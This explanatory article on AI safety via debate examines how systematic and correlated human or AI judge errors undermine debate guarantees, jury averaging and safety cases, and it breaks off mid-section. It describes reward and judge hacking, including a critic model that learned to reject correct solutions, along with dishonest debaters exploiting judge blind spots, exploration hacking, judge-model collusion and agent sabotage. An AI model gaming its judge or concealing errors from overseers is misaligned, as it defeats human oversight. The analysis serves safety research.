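# Systematic and correlated human judge error in AI safety via debate

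## How debate uses a human judge, and the ways a judge can be wrong

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot reliably answer or check by themselves. Two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, the judge names a winner, and the verdict is the reward both systems learn from. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors.

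The usual way of training a language model on human opinion is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), an account of 2019 experiments with human debaters, compares training when they can't to hiring a physicist and setting the pay by how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect physics. In this analogy, debate adds a second physicist, whose pay depends on exposing flaws in the first one's answers.

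### The game

Both AI systems see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither side benefits from letting the other's weak argument pass. In the original proposal, the debaters choose which answers to defend, and both may defend the same one.

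Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali because it is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Each statement can reverse the judge's opinion, so the debate should not stop just because the judge feels certain. It ends when the losing side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

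Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, stress that the 2018 debate proposal is about training AI systems rather than using finished ones, and that training changes the debaters while the judge stays fixed. The debate itself is no longer needed after training, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, keep only the first debater's opening answer. A wrong verdict during training still affects how the debaters behave later, because it reinforces whatever behaviour won.

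People are also too slow to judge every training debate. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, and most later experiments use a language model as the judge, usually one weaker than the debaters. Here, "judge" means either a person or a model in that role.

### From a large claim to a leaf question

Debaters cannot show the judge all of a long argument. In recursive debate, they split a disputed claim into smaller claims, pick one they disagree on, split that one again, and continue until the remaining dispute is small enough for the judge to settle directly.

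Irving and colleagues show this with an example about counting primes. In a smaller version, the question is how many primes there are from 50 to 57. The right answer is one, 53, but suppose Alice says two. Under the rules, she must give a count for each half of the range, and she claims one prime from 50 to 53 and one from 54 to 57. Bob disputes the second count. Alice splits that half again, claiming no primes in 54 and 55 and one in 56 and 57. Bob disputes the latter pair, so Alice has to say which of the two numbers is prime, and she says 57. The judge now only has to decide whether 57 is prime. Since 57 is 3 times 19, Bob wins.

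That last question is a leaf question, meaning one that the judge answers without further help. The term comes from picturing the debate as a tree, with the original claim as the trunk and the sub-claims as branches. Apart from answering the leaf question, the judge only had to check that Alice's counts added up. Doubling the range adds one round, so a range of about a million numbers needs around twenty rounds. The same narrowing works outside arithmetic. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute that starts with a large change to a computer program and narrows, step by step, to which version of a software library runs in production.

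Irving and colleagues base their hope for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Alice's false total forces her to make another false claim at every split, and Bob needs to follow only one of them to the end. They also proved a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. For any problem in this class, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally in a debate of polynomially many steps. They offered the theorem as an analogy and left open whether a person can fill the judge's role.

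Debate can also fail with a perfect judge. Bob had to know which half of the range contained the error, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that finding the flawed sub-problem may take far more computation than creating it. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into hard ones, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. This is a weakness of the debaters, and more capable or better-organised ones might overcome it. A judge who gets the leaf question wrong is a separate problem, because Bob can find the flaw, show it to the judge and still lose.

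### Random and systematic error

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the summary published alongside the original debate paper, acknowledges that people might misjudge even the simplest disputed fact, either because they lack the ability or because they believe what they want to believe. More recently, *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists biased and context-sensitive judgement first among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

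The harm from a mistake depends on whether it recurs. A judge might answer the same two questions in her head on ten different days. The first is whether 17 times 23 equals 391. It does, but on two of the days she drops a digit and says no. The second is whether 57 is prime. She wrongly says yes on all ten days, because she assumes an odd number is prime if it isn't in the multiplication tables she learned at school, which stopped at twelve times twelve.

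Her slips in multiplication are random errors because they vary each time she is asked, and most of her ten answers are right. Her answer about 57 is a systematic error, which she tends to repeat when that kind of question comes up, though not necessarily every time. If she were wrong about 57 on seven days out of ten, the majority would still be wrong, and asking her more often would make a wrong majority more likely. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that more sampling can overcome random error, but a procedure can avoid a systematic error only by asking different questions. The post makes this point about a "human oracle", the formal stand-in for the judge, and a "verifier machine", the full computation that puts questions to it.

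Judges can also err mostly in one direction across a set of questions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) sorted AI judges' mistakes into wrong answers the judge endorsed and right answers it rejected. Wrongly endorsed answers made up at least 70% of the mistakes in 14 of 20 experimental conditions. An imbalance this large is hard to explain as symmetric noise, but it doesn't show whether a judge would repeat a particular mistake if asked again.

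### Three ways for errors to be correlated

Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together. In debate, this can happen when the same question is asked repeatedly, across judges, and across questions. A remedy for one type of correlation may not help with the others.

When a judge answers the same question more than once, her errors are correlated if the cause of the mistake persists. The judge who trusts her multiplication tables applies the same rule to 57 on Monday and on Friday. An AI judge uses the same trained weights each time, so sampling it again is more likely to change its wording than its beliefs.

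Replacing her with ten colleagues helps only if their errors have different causes. People who attended similar schools may share the rule about primes, and AI models with similar training may share much more. *SLMJury* (2026) compared small language models as judges of whether answers are correct. The best of ten possible three-judge juries reached 89.61% accuracy, 0.06% above the best single judge, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. Irving and colleagues listed a majority vote of randomly chosen judges first among their remedies for biased judging, but the vote loses much of its value when judges make the same errors.

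A judge's errors are correlated across questions when several answers rest on one misconception. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, built a set of test questions around this pattern. One of their topics is supersonic aircraft. A judge who believes that nobody ever built a reliable one will probably think that in the 1970s the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight, when in fact it banned such flights. The same judge will probably also think that an accident in 2000 was a failed test flight, when it involved a commercial flight.

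Carro and colleagues measured the effect in AI judges by instructing them what to believe. Before any debate, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered about 91% of the specific questions correctly when told to hold the true general belief, and about 13% when told to hold the false one. The gap indicates how many separate mistakes one false premise can produce. However, a person's opinions are seldom so consistent, and the researchers wrote the questions so that each false answer followed from the false belief.

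This form of correlation is a particular problem for recursive debate, where the natural defence against a bad leaf question is to use a different one. In the earlier example with the numbers from 50 to 57, suppose Alice claims three primes, 51, 53 and 57. Bob can now dispute a flaw in either half of the range. If he disputes the first half, the debate ends at 51, which is 3 times 17 but, like 57, is missing from the judge's tables. If he disputes the second half, it ends at 57. The judge would wrongly accept either number as prime, so Bob loses whichever half he chooses. Asking the judge about both numbers would only appear to provide an independent check, because the judge would apply the same faulty rule to both.

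### Why it matters that debaters can predict the error

Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Carro and colleagues credit the term to Voudouris, Witte and Akata's *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Judge hacking is a special case of reward hacking, in which an AI system learns to collect reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. Wells and colleagues saw an example when they trained one model to solve mathematics problems and another to criticise the solutions before a weaker AI judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions.

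A single AI system can hack a judge too, so experimenters usually test what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes consultancy as one expert arguing for one of two answers while the judge asks questions. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, calls it the stand-in for RLHF and gives the consultant an even chance of having to defend the wrong answer. If judges do better after a debate than after a consultancy, the opponent is a likely reason. In training experiments such as that of Wells and colleagues, the consultant proposes an answer and receives the judge's verdict on it as reward, with no critic involved.

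Random error does comparatively little to help a debater trying to exploit the judge. A judge who errs unpredictably on one leaf question in ten still rewards the true side nine times in ten, and neither debater can plan around the errors. But the judge who believes that 57 is prime rewards the false side every time a debate reaches 57. The debaters largely control how often that happens, since their claims and challenges determine which leaf question comes up. Even if Alice honestly gives the correct total of one, Bob can falsely dispute the count for the upper half of the range and lead her down to 57, where the judge will side with him. The debaters don't need to understand the judge's psychology to learn to exploit the error, because training reinforces whatever has earned more reward on average, and a systematic error shifts that average.

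Debaters can also influence the verdict on a given question by how they argue. In the 2019 experiments, Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest human debaters steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case and exploited ambiguous wording. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that devices such as jargon and extra length moved human verdicts by a combined 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

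Debaters choose what the judge sees, so the judge's error rate on ordinary questions can badly understate the error rate in debates. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* raises the possibility that trained debaters would concentrate their questions in the small fraction where people are wrong. A mild version of this appeared in the first debate experiment. Irving and colleagues used a small neural network as the judge and had it identify handwritten digits from six visible pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater each declared a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the judge picked the honest side's digit for 88.9% of the images.

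Debate removed most of the judge's errors. The judge's mistakes on random pixels had shown no obvious pattern, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on the digits 8 and 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules of the game caused this, because debaters could reveal only a digit's bright pixels, so the honest debater couldn't point to a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke. The dishonest debater exploited this weakness without having a description of it, using a search program that tried thousands of continuations before each move and scored them with the judge itself. Debaters would have less direct access to a human judge's mind.

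## State what the guarantee assumes about the judge

A guarantee for debate is a proof that, under stated assumptions, training rewards correct answers. Anyone relying on such a proof needs to know where it uses the judge's answers and what it assumes about them.

### The full computation and the shortcut

Formal work on debate represents the judge by the human oracle, H, which takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. It returns probabilities because people don't always answer the same way. The judge who agreed on eight days out of ten that 17 times 23 equals 391 has a probability of about 0.8 of saying yes to that question. For "Is 57 prime?" her probability of saying yes is close to 1. Random error puts some of the probability on the wrong answer, while systematic error puts most of it there. H can also represent a population, in which case each probability is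 the chance that a randomly chosen person would give that answer.

The verifier machine, M, is the complete procedure for settling a large question with H's help. To count primes, M would send every number in the range to H and add up the answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives a less mathematical example, a plan for reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to collect the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, so M sends that question to H. M(H) is the answer M produces when H supplies the judgements.

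Running M is usually impractical. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe an M that generates every possible argument and counterargument and consults a judge at the end of every path. Debate follows only one path, but if both debaters can foresee how the others would end, the path they take is evidence of what the whole tree would have shown. Buhl and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, which covers a tiny fraction of the possible lines of play but still gives some evidence of who plays better. Counting the primes in a range of a million numbers takes a million questions with M but only one with debate.

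### Two claims that can fail separately

A guarantee built this way needs two claims. The first is that M(H) is safe, meaning the full computation gives reliable answers even though fallible people supply the judgements. The second is that debate training leads an AI system to the answer M(H) would give. Buhl and colleagues take this indirect route because nobody can compare the system's answers with the truth. Both claims allow for some error, because training only gets close to the best possible strategies. The system therefore reproduces a slightly altered M, whose answers must also be mostly true.

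Much of the theory of debate concerns the second claim. Obfuscated arguments, which can arise even with a perfect judge, threaten this claim. So does exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them.

A biased judge can make the first claim false even if the second holds. If H's wrong answers make M(H) false, a protocol that reproduces M(H) perfectly will reproduce the false answer, and better debaters will reproduce it more reliably. Buhl and colleagues similarly point out that more exploration does not necessarily improve results when the reward is bad.

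Correct leaf answers alone don't make M(H) safe either. Buhl and colleagues describe a debater who defines a term differently from one sub-claim to the next. A judge who sees only one leaf question could answer it correctly without noticing the switch. Fixing this requires changing M or the rules of debate, not just making the judge more accurate.

### What the proofs count as a correct answer

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. In prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, for example, the correct answer to a leaf question is defined as whatever the oracle returns. Under that definition, the judge who calls 57 prime is right. A proof of this kind can establish the second claim, but the first needs separate support.

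An early mathematical model of debate also left out judges who get leaf questions wrong. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, reduced debate to a game of revealing facts. The world is a long list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and the question asks for a quantity that depends on some of them. Both debaters know the whole list. They take turns revealing N features each, and the judge updates her belief after each reveal by the rules of probability. The debater whose answer is closer to her final belief wins.

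If the true answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them, and optimal play leads to the truth. If it depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as large as the scale allows. Kovařík and Carey's example is a claim that is true only if every feature in a set has the value 1. The honest debater has to reveal the whole set, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. Recursive debate eases this problem by making the challenger name a false part of the claim.

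The judge in this model starts with an accurate idea of how likely each possible world is, and she never misreads a feature. Kovařík and Carey suggest studying a judge whose starting beliefs are biased, and warn that with such a judge their worst cases "might become the norm". They also mention that debaters might find a "bug" in the human judge. Within their model, a biased starting belief is the milder problem, because a debater with enough turns can correct it by revealing every relevant feature, unless the judge has ruled out the truth altogether. Revealing a feature doesn't help if she misreads it, as the judge does with 57.

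Kovařík and Carey also propose a warning sign. If reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. A small change doesn't show that the debate tracks the truth, because in their example with one turn too few, the judge ends up with the same wrong belief whoever speaks first.

### Doubly-efficient debate and noisy judges

Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) is designed for judges whose answers vary. It is called doubly efficient because it limits the work required of both the honest debater and the verifier. Alice carries out M step by step, and wherever a step needs human judgement, she states how likely a person is to say yes. Bob can stop her at any step he thinks is wrong, and the verifier consults people only if he does.

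In the caffeine example, suppose Alice excludes a study and says there is a three-in-four chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, so the verifier asks a group of raters whether they find one. If the share who do is close enough to three-quarters, Alice wins.

In the model, each of H's answers is an independent draw, so averaging enough of them removes most of the noise and gives an estimate close to H's true probability. Small estimation errors could still add up over a long computation, so the theorem also requires M to be insensitive to them. This requirement, called K-Lipschitz continuity, means that replacing H with any other oracle must change M's probability of outputting yes by less than K times the largest difference between the two oracles on any single question.

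An average over a population meets this condition with a small K, because slightly wrong probabilities for individual people barely change it. Whether the number of yes answers is odd or even doesn't meet the condition with a small K, because changing a single answer reverses the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that asking for such a statistic is hardly meaningful when the answers are uncertain.

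Under these conditions, the honest side wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises that probability. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K but does not depend on the length of the computation. The constants are so large that even with K equal to 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million judgements on one disputed step. The theorem therefore describes how the number of judgements grows and shouldn't be read as a sampling plan.

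None of this corrects a systematic error. Suppose the excluded study is sound, but three-quarters of people wrongly see a flaw in it. Alice then wins the dispute because her figure accurately predicts what the raters will say. Asking more raters would only give a more precise estimate of how many people make the mistake.

The condition on M doesn't protect against stable errors in H either. If H is stably wrong on even one question, the largest difference between H and an oracle that is always right is close to 1. When K is at least 1, the condition then allows M's answer to change completely between the two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can verify computations when the oracle is wrong on some subset of questions.

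Their model also assumes that both debaters can accurately predict human judgement on any question, and they acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems. An honest debater needs this ability in order to state the right probabilities. But a dishonest debater who has the same ability and knows the true answers also knows where the judge goes wrong.

### What prover-estimator debate adds

Prover-estimator debate addresses obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Bob can express reasonable doubt about the sub-claims that might be flawed without having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and the process repeats one level down. At the last level the judge answers, and the difference between the judge's answer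 and Bob's probability determines the final reward.

The protocol needs arguments whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in these probabilities, a property called ρ-stability. If every sub-claim has at most a small probability of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρ times that limit. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. The majority would still favour the drug if up to a sixth of all the studies had critical flaws, and ρ here is 4.

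A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after three of the authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The honest prover needs stability to win. The protection against a dishonest prover does not depend on it, so when Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even if her claim is true.

The last round shows the effect of a systematic error. Suppose the final question is whether 57 is prime. Bob honestly gives a probability of 2%, and Alice says this is too low. The judge says that 57 is prime, which counts as 1, so Alice gains 0.98 and Bob loses 0.98. If Bob had said 98%, he would have lost only 0.02. Over many debates, this reward trains Bob to predict the judge's answers, including her wrong ones.

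Stability limits the effect of slight doubt about each sub-claim, but it doesn't protect against such errors. A conclusion that rests entirely on one leaf question has a ρ of 1, the lowest possible value for a conclusion that depends on its sub-claims at all, yet one stable mistake on that leaf still reverses the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human input among the problems they want future protocols to reduce.

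The newest protocol still makes the assumption. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026, improves on prover-estimator debate for the same class of problems. It also proves that no protocol can do better on this class if it uses human judgement only as a black box, by asking questions and receiving answers. The protocol gets no independent evidence that those answers are true.

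A different condition on M does cover systematic error. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study proofs with one AI system and no opponent. One of their settings requires a "robust" computation, whose output stays the same when up to a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. This condition limits how many answers are wrong, whatever the reason, so it applies to stable mistakes too. They consider it natural because an output that depends on a few error-prone human answers isn't very meaningful. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people, though correlated errors would weaken both remedies. Some debate protocols use a related assumption, an error budget, which limits the share of questions the judge gets wrong.

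### A claim with 200 leaf questions

Many important claims are not robust in this sense. Suppose Alice correctly claims that a program handles all 200 types of input safely. Each type gives one leaf question, and the claim stands only if the judge answers all 200 correctly. The judge is right on 99% of such questions and always wrong on the other 1%, which are scattered without any pattern.

The chance that she is right about all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one bad leaf is about 87%. If someone picked the disputed leaf at random, Alice would lose only one debate in a hundred. A hostile Bob who knows the judge will challenge a bad leaf whenever there is one, so he will win about 87% of the time.

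The debate worked as designed. M would also reject the claim, because it would put all 200 questions to the judge and get the same wrong answer. The debate therefore reproduced M(H), and the second claim of the guarantee holds even though M(H) is wrong.

If the judge instead had a 1% chance of misjudging any question each time she heard it, Bob would win only one in a hundred debates, whichever leaf he chose. Asking her three times and taking the majority answer would reduce his chance of winning to about 3 in 10,000.

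Improving the judge helps, but longer arguments cancel the gain. If she were stably wrong on only 0.1% of questions, the chance of a bad leaf among 200 would fall to about 18%, but with 2,000 leaves it would be back to about 86%. To keep the chance at 5% for 200 leaves, she could be wrong on no more than about one question in 3,900.

These figures depend on the errors being scattered. If the errors all fell within one topic, and each claim stayed within one topic, 1% of claims would have only bad leaves and the other 99% would have none. The average risk would be far lower, unless debaters could steer arguments into the bad topic.

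Alice may also have more than one way to make her case. If she can break the same claim down in ten ways, each with 200 leaves, the chance that at least one breakdown contains no bad leaf is about 76%. She would have to know the judge well enough to choose that breakdown. The 76% figure also assumes that the breakdowns are independent, which is unlikely if one misconception affects them all.

A judge's error can also let a false claim survive. Suppose the program mishandles one of 200 types of input, but Alice says it handles them all safely. Bob finds the false leaf and challenges it, but the judge wrongly accepts it. The other 199 leaves are true, so Bob has no honest objection left. M(H) would also accept the claim.

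For a false claim fixed in advance, there is a 1% chance that the judge gets its one false leaf wrong. But Alice may have many false claims to choose from. If she has 100, each resting on a different false leaf, there is about a 63% chance that the judge would wrongly accept at least one. During training, she can find such a claim by trial and error.

A proof can account for human mistakes. Zhang and colleagues do this for a person who questions a single AI system, accepts its claim after enough passed checks and rejects it after one failure. Their guarantee for true claims multiplies the chances of success at each check. With 200 checks, perfect answers from the AI system and a person who is right 99% of the time, the guaranteed acceptance rate is only about 13%, by the same arithmetic as in the example. For false claims, the proof needs a limit on how often a check wrongly passes that holds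 however the AI system steers the conversation. Anyone applying the proof has to supply limits on both kinds of error, and the limit on wrong passes is hard to justify if the person has a stable blind spot that the AI system can reach.

### Human error in the safety case

The 2025 paper by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to connect these proofs to a real use of AI. It sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger is sabotage, such as producing false results.

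Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so they focus on systematic error, which has two possible sources. People can be wrong about reality, and the model that stands in for them as judge can misjudge their opinions. The judge model might even misrepresent those opinions deliberately, in collusion with the system being trained. The sketch requires a limit on both kinds of error.

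For the human part, they propose trial debates on questions with known answers, for example in mathematics. They list three weaknesses in this evidence: results from mathematics may not carry over to areas without known answers, people may have unnoticed biases, and it is unclear how low systematic error must be. The 200-leaf example suggests that the acceptable error rate depends on the length of the argument, since a rate that is harmless in a short argument can ruin a long one.

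Buhl and colleagues reduce the problem by limiting the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excluding value judgements. They expect less moral and emotional bias on these questions, though reasoning failures would remain. They call good human input one of the most challenging parts of the case.

Even in this narrower area, some leaf questions may not have clear answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether a different AI agent is scheming. Misjudging this could invalidate every safety assessment that cites the experiment. According to the paper, current protocols assume that one person can judge each sub-task clearly and correctly, but experts are likely to disagree about some of them. Splitting up the problem still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the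 whole, but whether they are is an open question for alignment research.

Even if a developer shows that the trained system is rarely wrong, that might not be enough, as the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains in its 2025 research agenda. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as if they were randomly distributed among the questions, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced system can choose where they occur. In the 200-leaf example, that choice raised the number of debates lost from 1 in 100 to 87 in 100.

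The safety case assumes that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and limits what a few errors can achieve. The agent works in a sealed datacentre that developers reset after each run, and the developers must show that successful sabotage would take more bad actions than the error rate allows. If an agent took 10,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 0.1%, developers should expect about ten bad ones, so sabotage would have to require clearly more than ten.

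But the error rate in this calculation comes from the debate guarantee, which depends on the assumption about human judgement. The sketch also relies on continued training during use to stop the error rate from rising. That training uses the same kind of judge, so it would not train the agent to stop giving a false answer that the judge always accepts. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

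## Check whether repeated questions or larger juries can help

When a judge's errors threaten a guarantee, we can ask her again or ask more judges. Both remedies average the answers, so they remove only the part of the error that differs from one answer to the next. We can estimate the benefit with simple arithmetic, and several research groups have measured the quantities needed.

### What repetition converges on

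Suppose a judge answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.6 each time she hears it, independently of her earlier answers. The majority of 3 answers is right about 65% of the time, the majority of 11 about 75%, and the majority of 101 about 98%. With more answers, the share that are correct tends to get closer to 60%, so the majority becomes almost certain to be right.

If a judge answers a question correctly with probability 0.4 and is asked it many times, the share of correct answers settles near 40%, and the majority of 101 independent answers is right only about 2% of the time. With more repetition, the majority converges on the answer the judge is most likely to give, whether or not it is true.

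A majority vote also magnifies a judge's slight bias. If each of the judge's answers is independently right with probability 0.4, a debater defending the false answer wins 60% of debates decided by one answer and 98% of those decided by the majority of 101. Rewarding debaters with the average verdict avoids this magnification, but the false side still receives 0.6 on average, against 0.4 for the true side. Averaging more answers reduces noise in the reward, which only makes that difference easier for debaters to learn.

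### Condorcet's jury theorem

The same arithmetic applies to 101 people who each answer once. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, trace the idea to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published the first such theorem in 1785. A group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct. Each of n voters, where n is odd, is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

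P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If p is above one-half, P(n) rises with n and approaches 1. If p is below one-half, P(n) falls towards 0, and the best jury has one member.

A debate has two sides, so a choice between two options is realistic. The other assumptions are harder to defend. All the jurors read the same transcript, so a misleading argument reaches all of them. Also, p has to exceed one-half on the question in dispute, and a judge's average accuracy on ordinary questions cannot establish that it does.

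Suppose each judge is right with probability 0.9 on 60% of questions, and with probability 0.3 on the other 40%, where a common misconception misleads most people. Averaged over all questions, a judge is right 66% of the time, which seems to satisfy the theorem. A jury of three does slightly better, at 67%. But a jury of 101 gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy falls to 60%. If debaters can steer every dispute to a misleading question, the false side wins 70% of debates before one judge and almost all of them before the large jury.

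In a handbook chapter with the same title, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that voters' independence is in tension with their competence. The example can illustrate this. Among the misleading questions alone, the judges err independently but are usually wrong. Across all the questions, they are usually right but no longer independent, because they tend to fail on the same ones. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's view, the conclusion that huge groups are infallible comes from unjustified premises. They defend the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable, but even that fails in this example.

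### How many independent judges a panel is worth

The correlation ρ between two judges' errors measures how strongly they tend to fail on the same questions. It is 0 if knowing one judge's mistakes doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same questions.

Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and every pair of judges has correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n errors combines n individual variances with n(n − 1) shared terms of size ρσ², all divided by n². This simplifies to σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The average of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

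m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, 100 judges count as about three. However many judges join, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

These correlations are realistic. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and an average of 0.77 among three AI models that forecast the same 568 questions. The 0.39 figure comes from a panel of nine AI judges.

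The effective number of judges measures how much a panel's average fluctuates, and it can overstate the panel's accuracy. In the example with misleading questions, the correlation is also about 0.39, so the 101 judges are equivalent to roughly 2.6 independent ones. Three independent judges who were each right 66% of the time would reach 73% accuracy by majority vote, but the jury of 101 reached only 60%. The jury's verdicts were very stable, including its wrong verdicts on the misleading questions.

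A large panel can therefore look more trustworthy than it is. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgments cuts random noise to 29% of one evaluator's, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

Disagreement among the judges does not reveal the problem either. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part specific to that judge. Averaging shrinks only the individual parts. Disagreement also depends only on the individual parts, so a panel with a large shared error can be nearly unanimous. They prove that the scores alone cannot reveal the shared error. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better.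 Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as questions with known answers.

Afrin and Shihab also consider an AI system that generates K candidate answers and submits the one the panel scores highest. This selection favours answers that the panel overrates. Under their assumptions, and ignoring any constant bias, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v ln K), where v reflects the spread of the panel's average error. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises this limit by about 70%. Adding judges lowers v, but not below the part that comes from errors the judges share. Training is a similar but much longer search, so it can exploit those shared errors.

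### Related questions and pooled evidence

A judge can approach a claim through several related questions instead of asking the same one repeatedly. Suppose the majority of her answers to 20 leaf questions decides the claim. If she has an independent 5% chance of error on each, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion times, because at least 11 answers have to be wrong. If all 20 answers rest on one belief that has a 5% chance of being false, the majority is wrong 5% of the time.

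Partial independence doesn't help much. If there is a 1% chance that a misconception makes all 20 answers wrong, and every other error is independent, the majority is still wrong about 1% of the time. The shared error causes nearly all of this risk, even though it is a small part of the judge's total error.

Correlation helps, however, when a claim needs every leaf to be true. If the judge has a 5% chance of error on each of 20 leaves, she gets them all right 36% of the time when the errors are independent and 95% of the time when they all come from one shared misconception. Whether shared errors are harmful therefore depends on how the argument combines its leaves, and they do the most damage where the leaves are supposed to check one another.

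Safety assessments of AI systems often combine evidence in this way. Suppose ten tests look for signs that an AI agent would sabotage its developers' work. A safe agent passes every test, and an unsafe one passes each test with probability one-third. Before the tests, the agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the tests are independent, an agent that passes all ten has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of being unsafe.

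Now suppose all ten tests assume the same theory of how an unsafe agent would behave, and the theory has a 5% chance of being false. If it is false, an unsafe agent passes every test. After ten passes, the chance that the agent is unsafe is about 1 in 21, and another ten tests built on the same theory would barely change that.

Debate has no good method yet for aggregating correlated evidence. Splitting the safety claim into ten leaves, one for each test, can make the problem harder to see. The judge may assess each test reasonably but still combine them wrongly, because no leaf covers how much the results depend on one another. A debater could add a leaf question about that dependence, but people may systematically misjudge it. Checking the tests in pairs isn't enough, since a group of results can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated.

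### Tests on panels of AI judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation of 0.39 using nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and five judges provided 90% of that independence.

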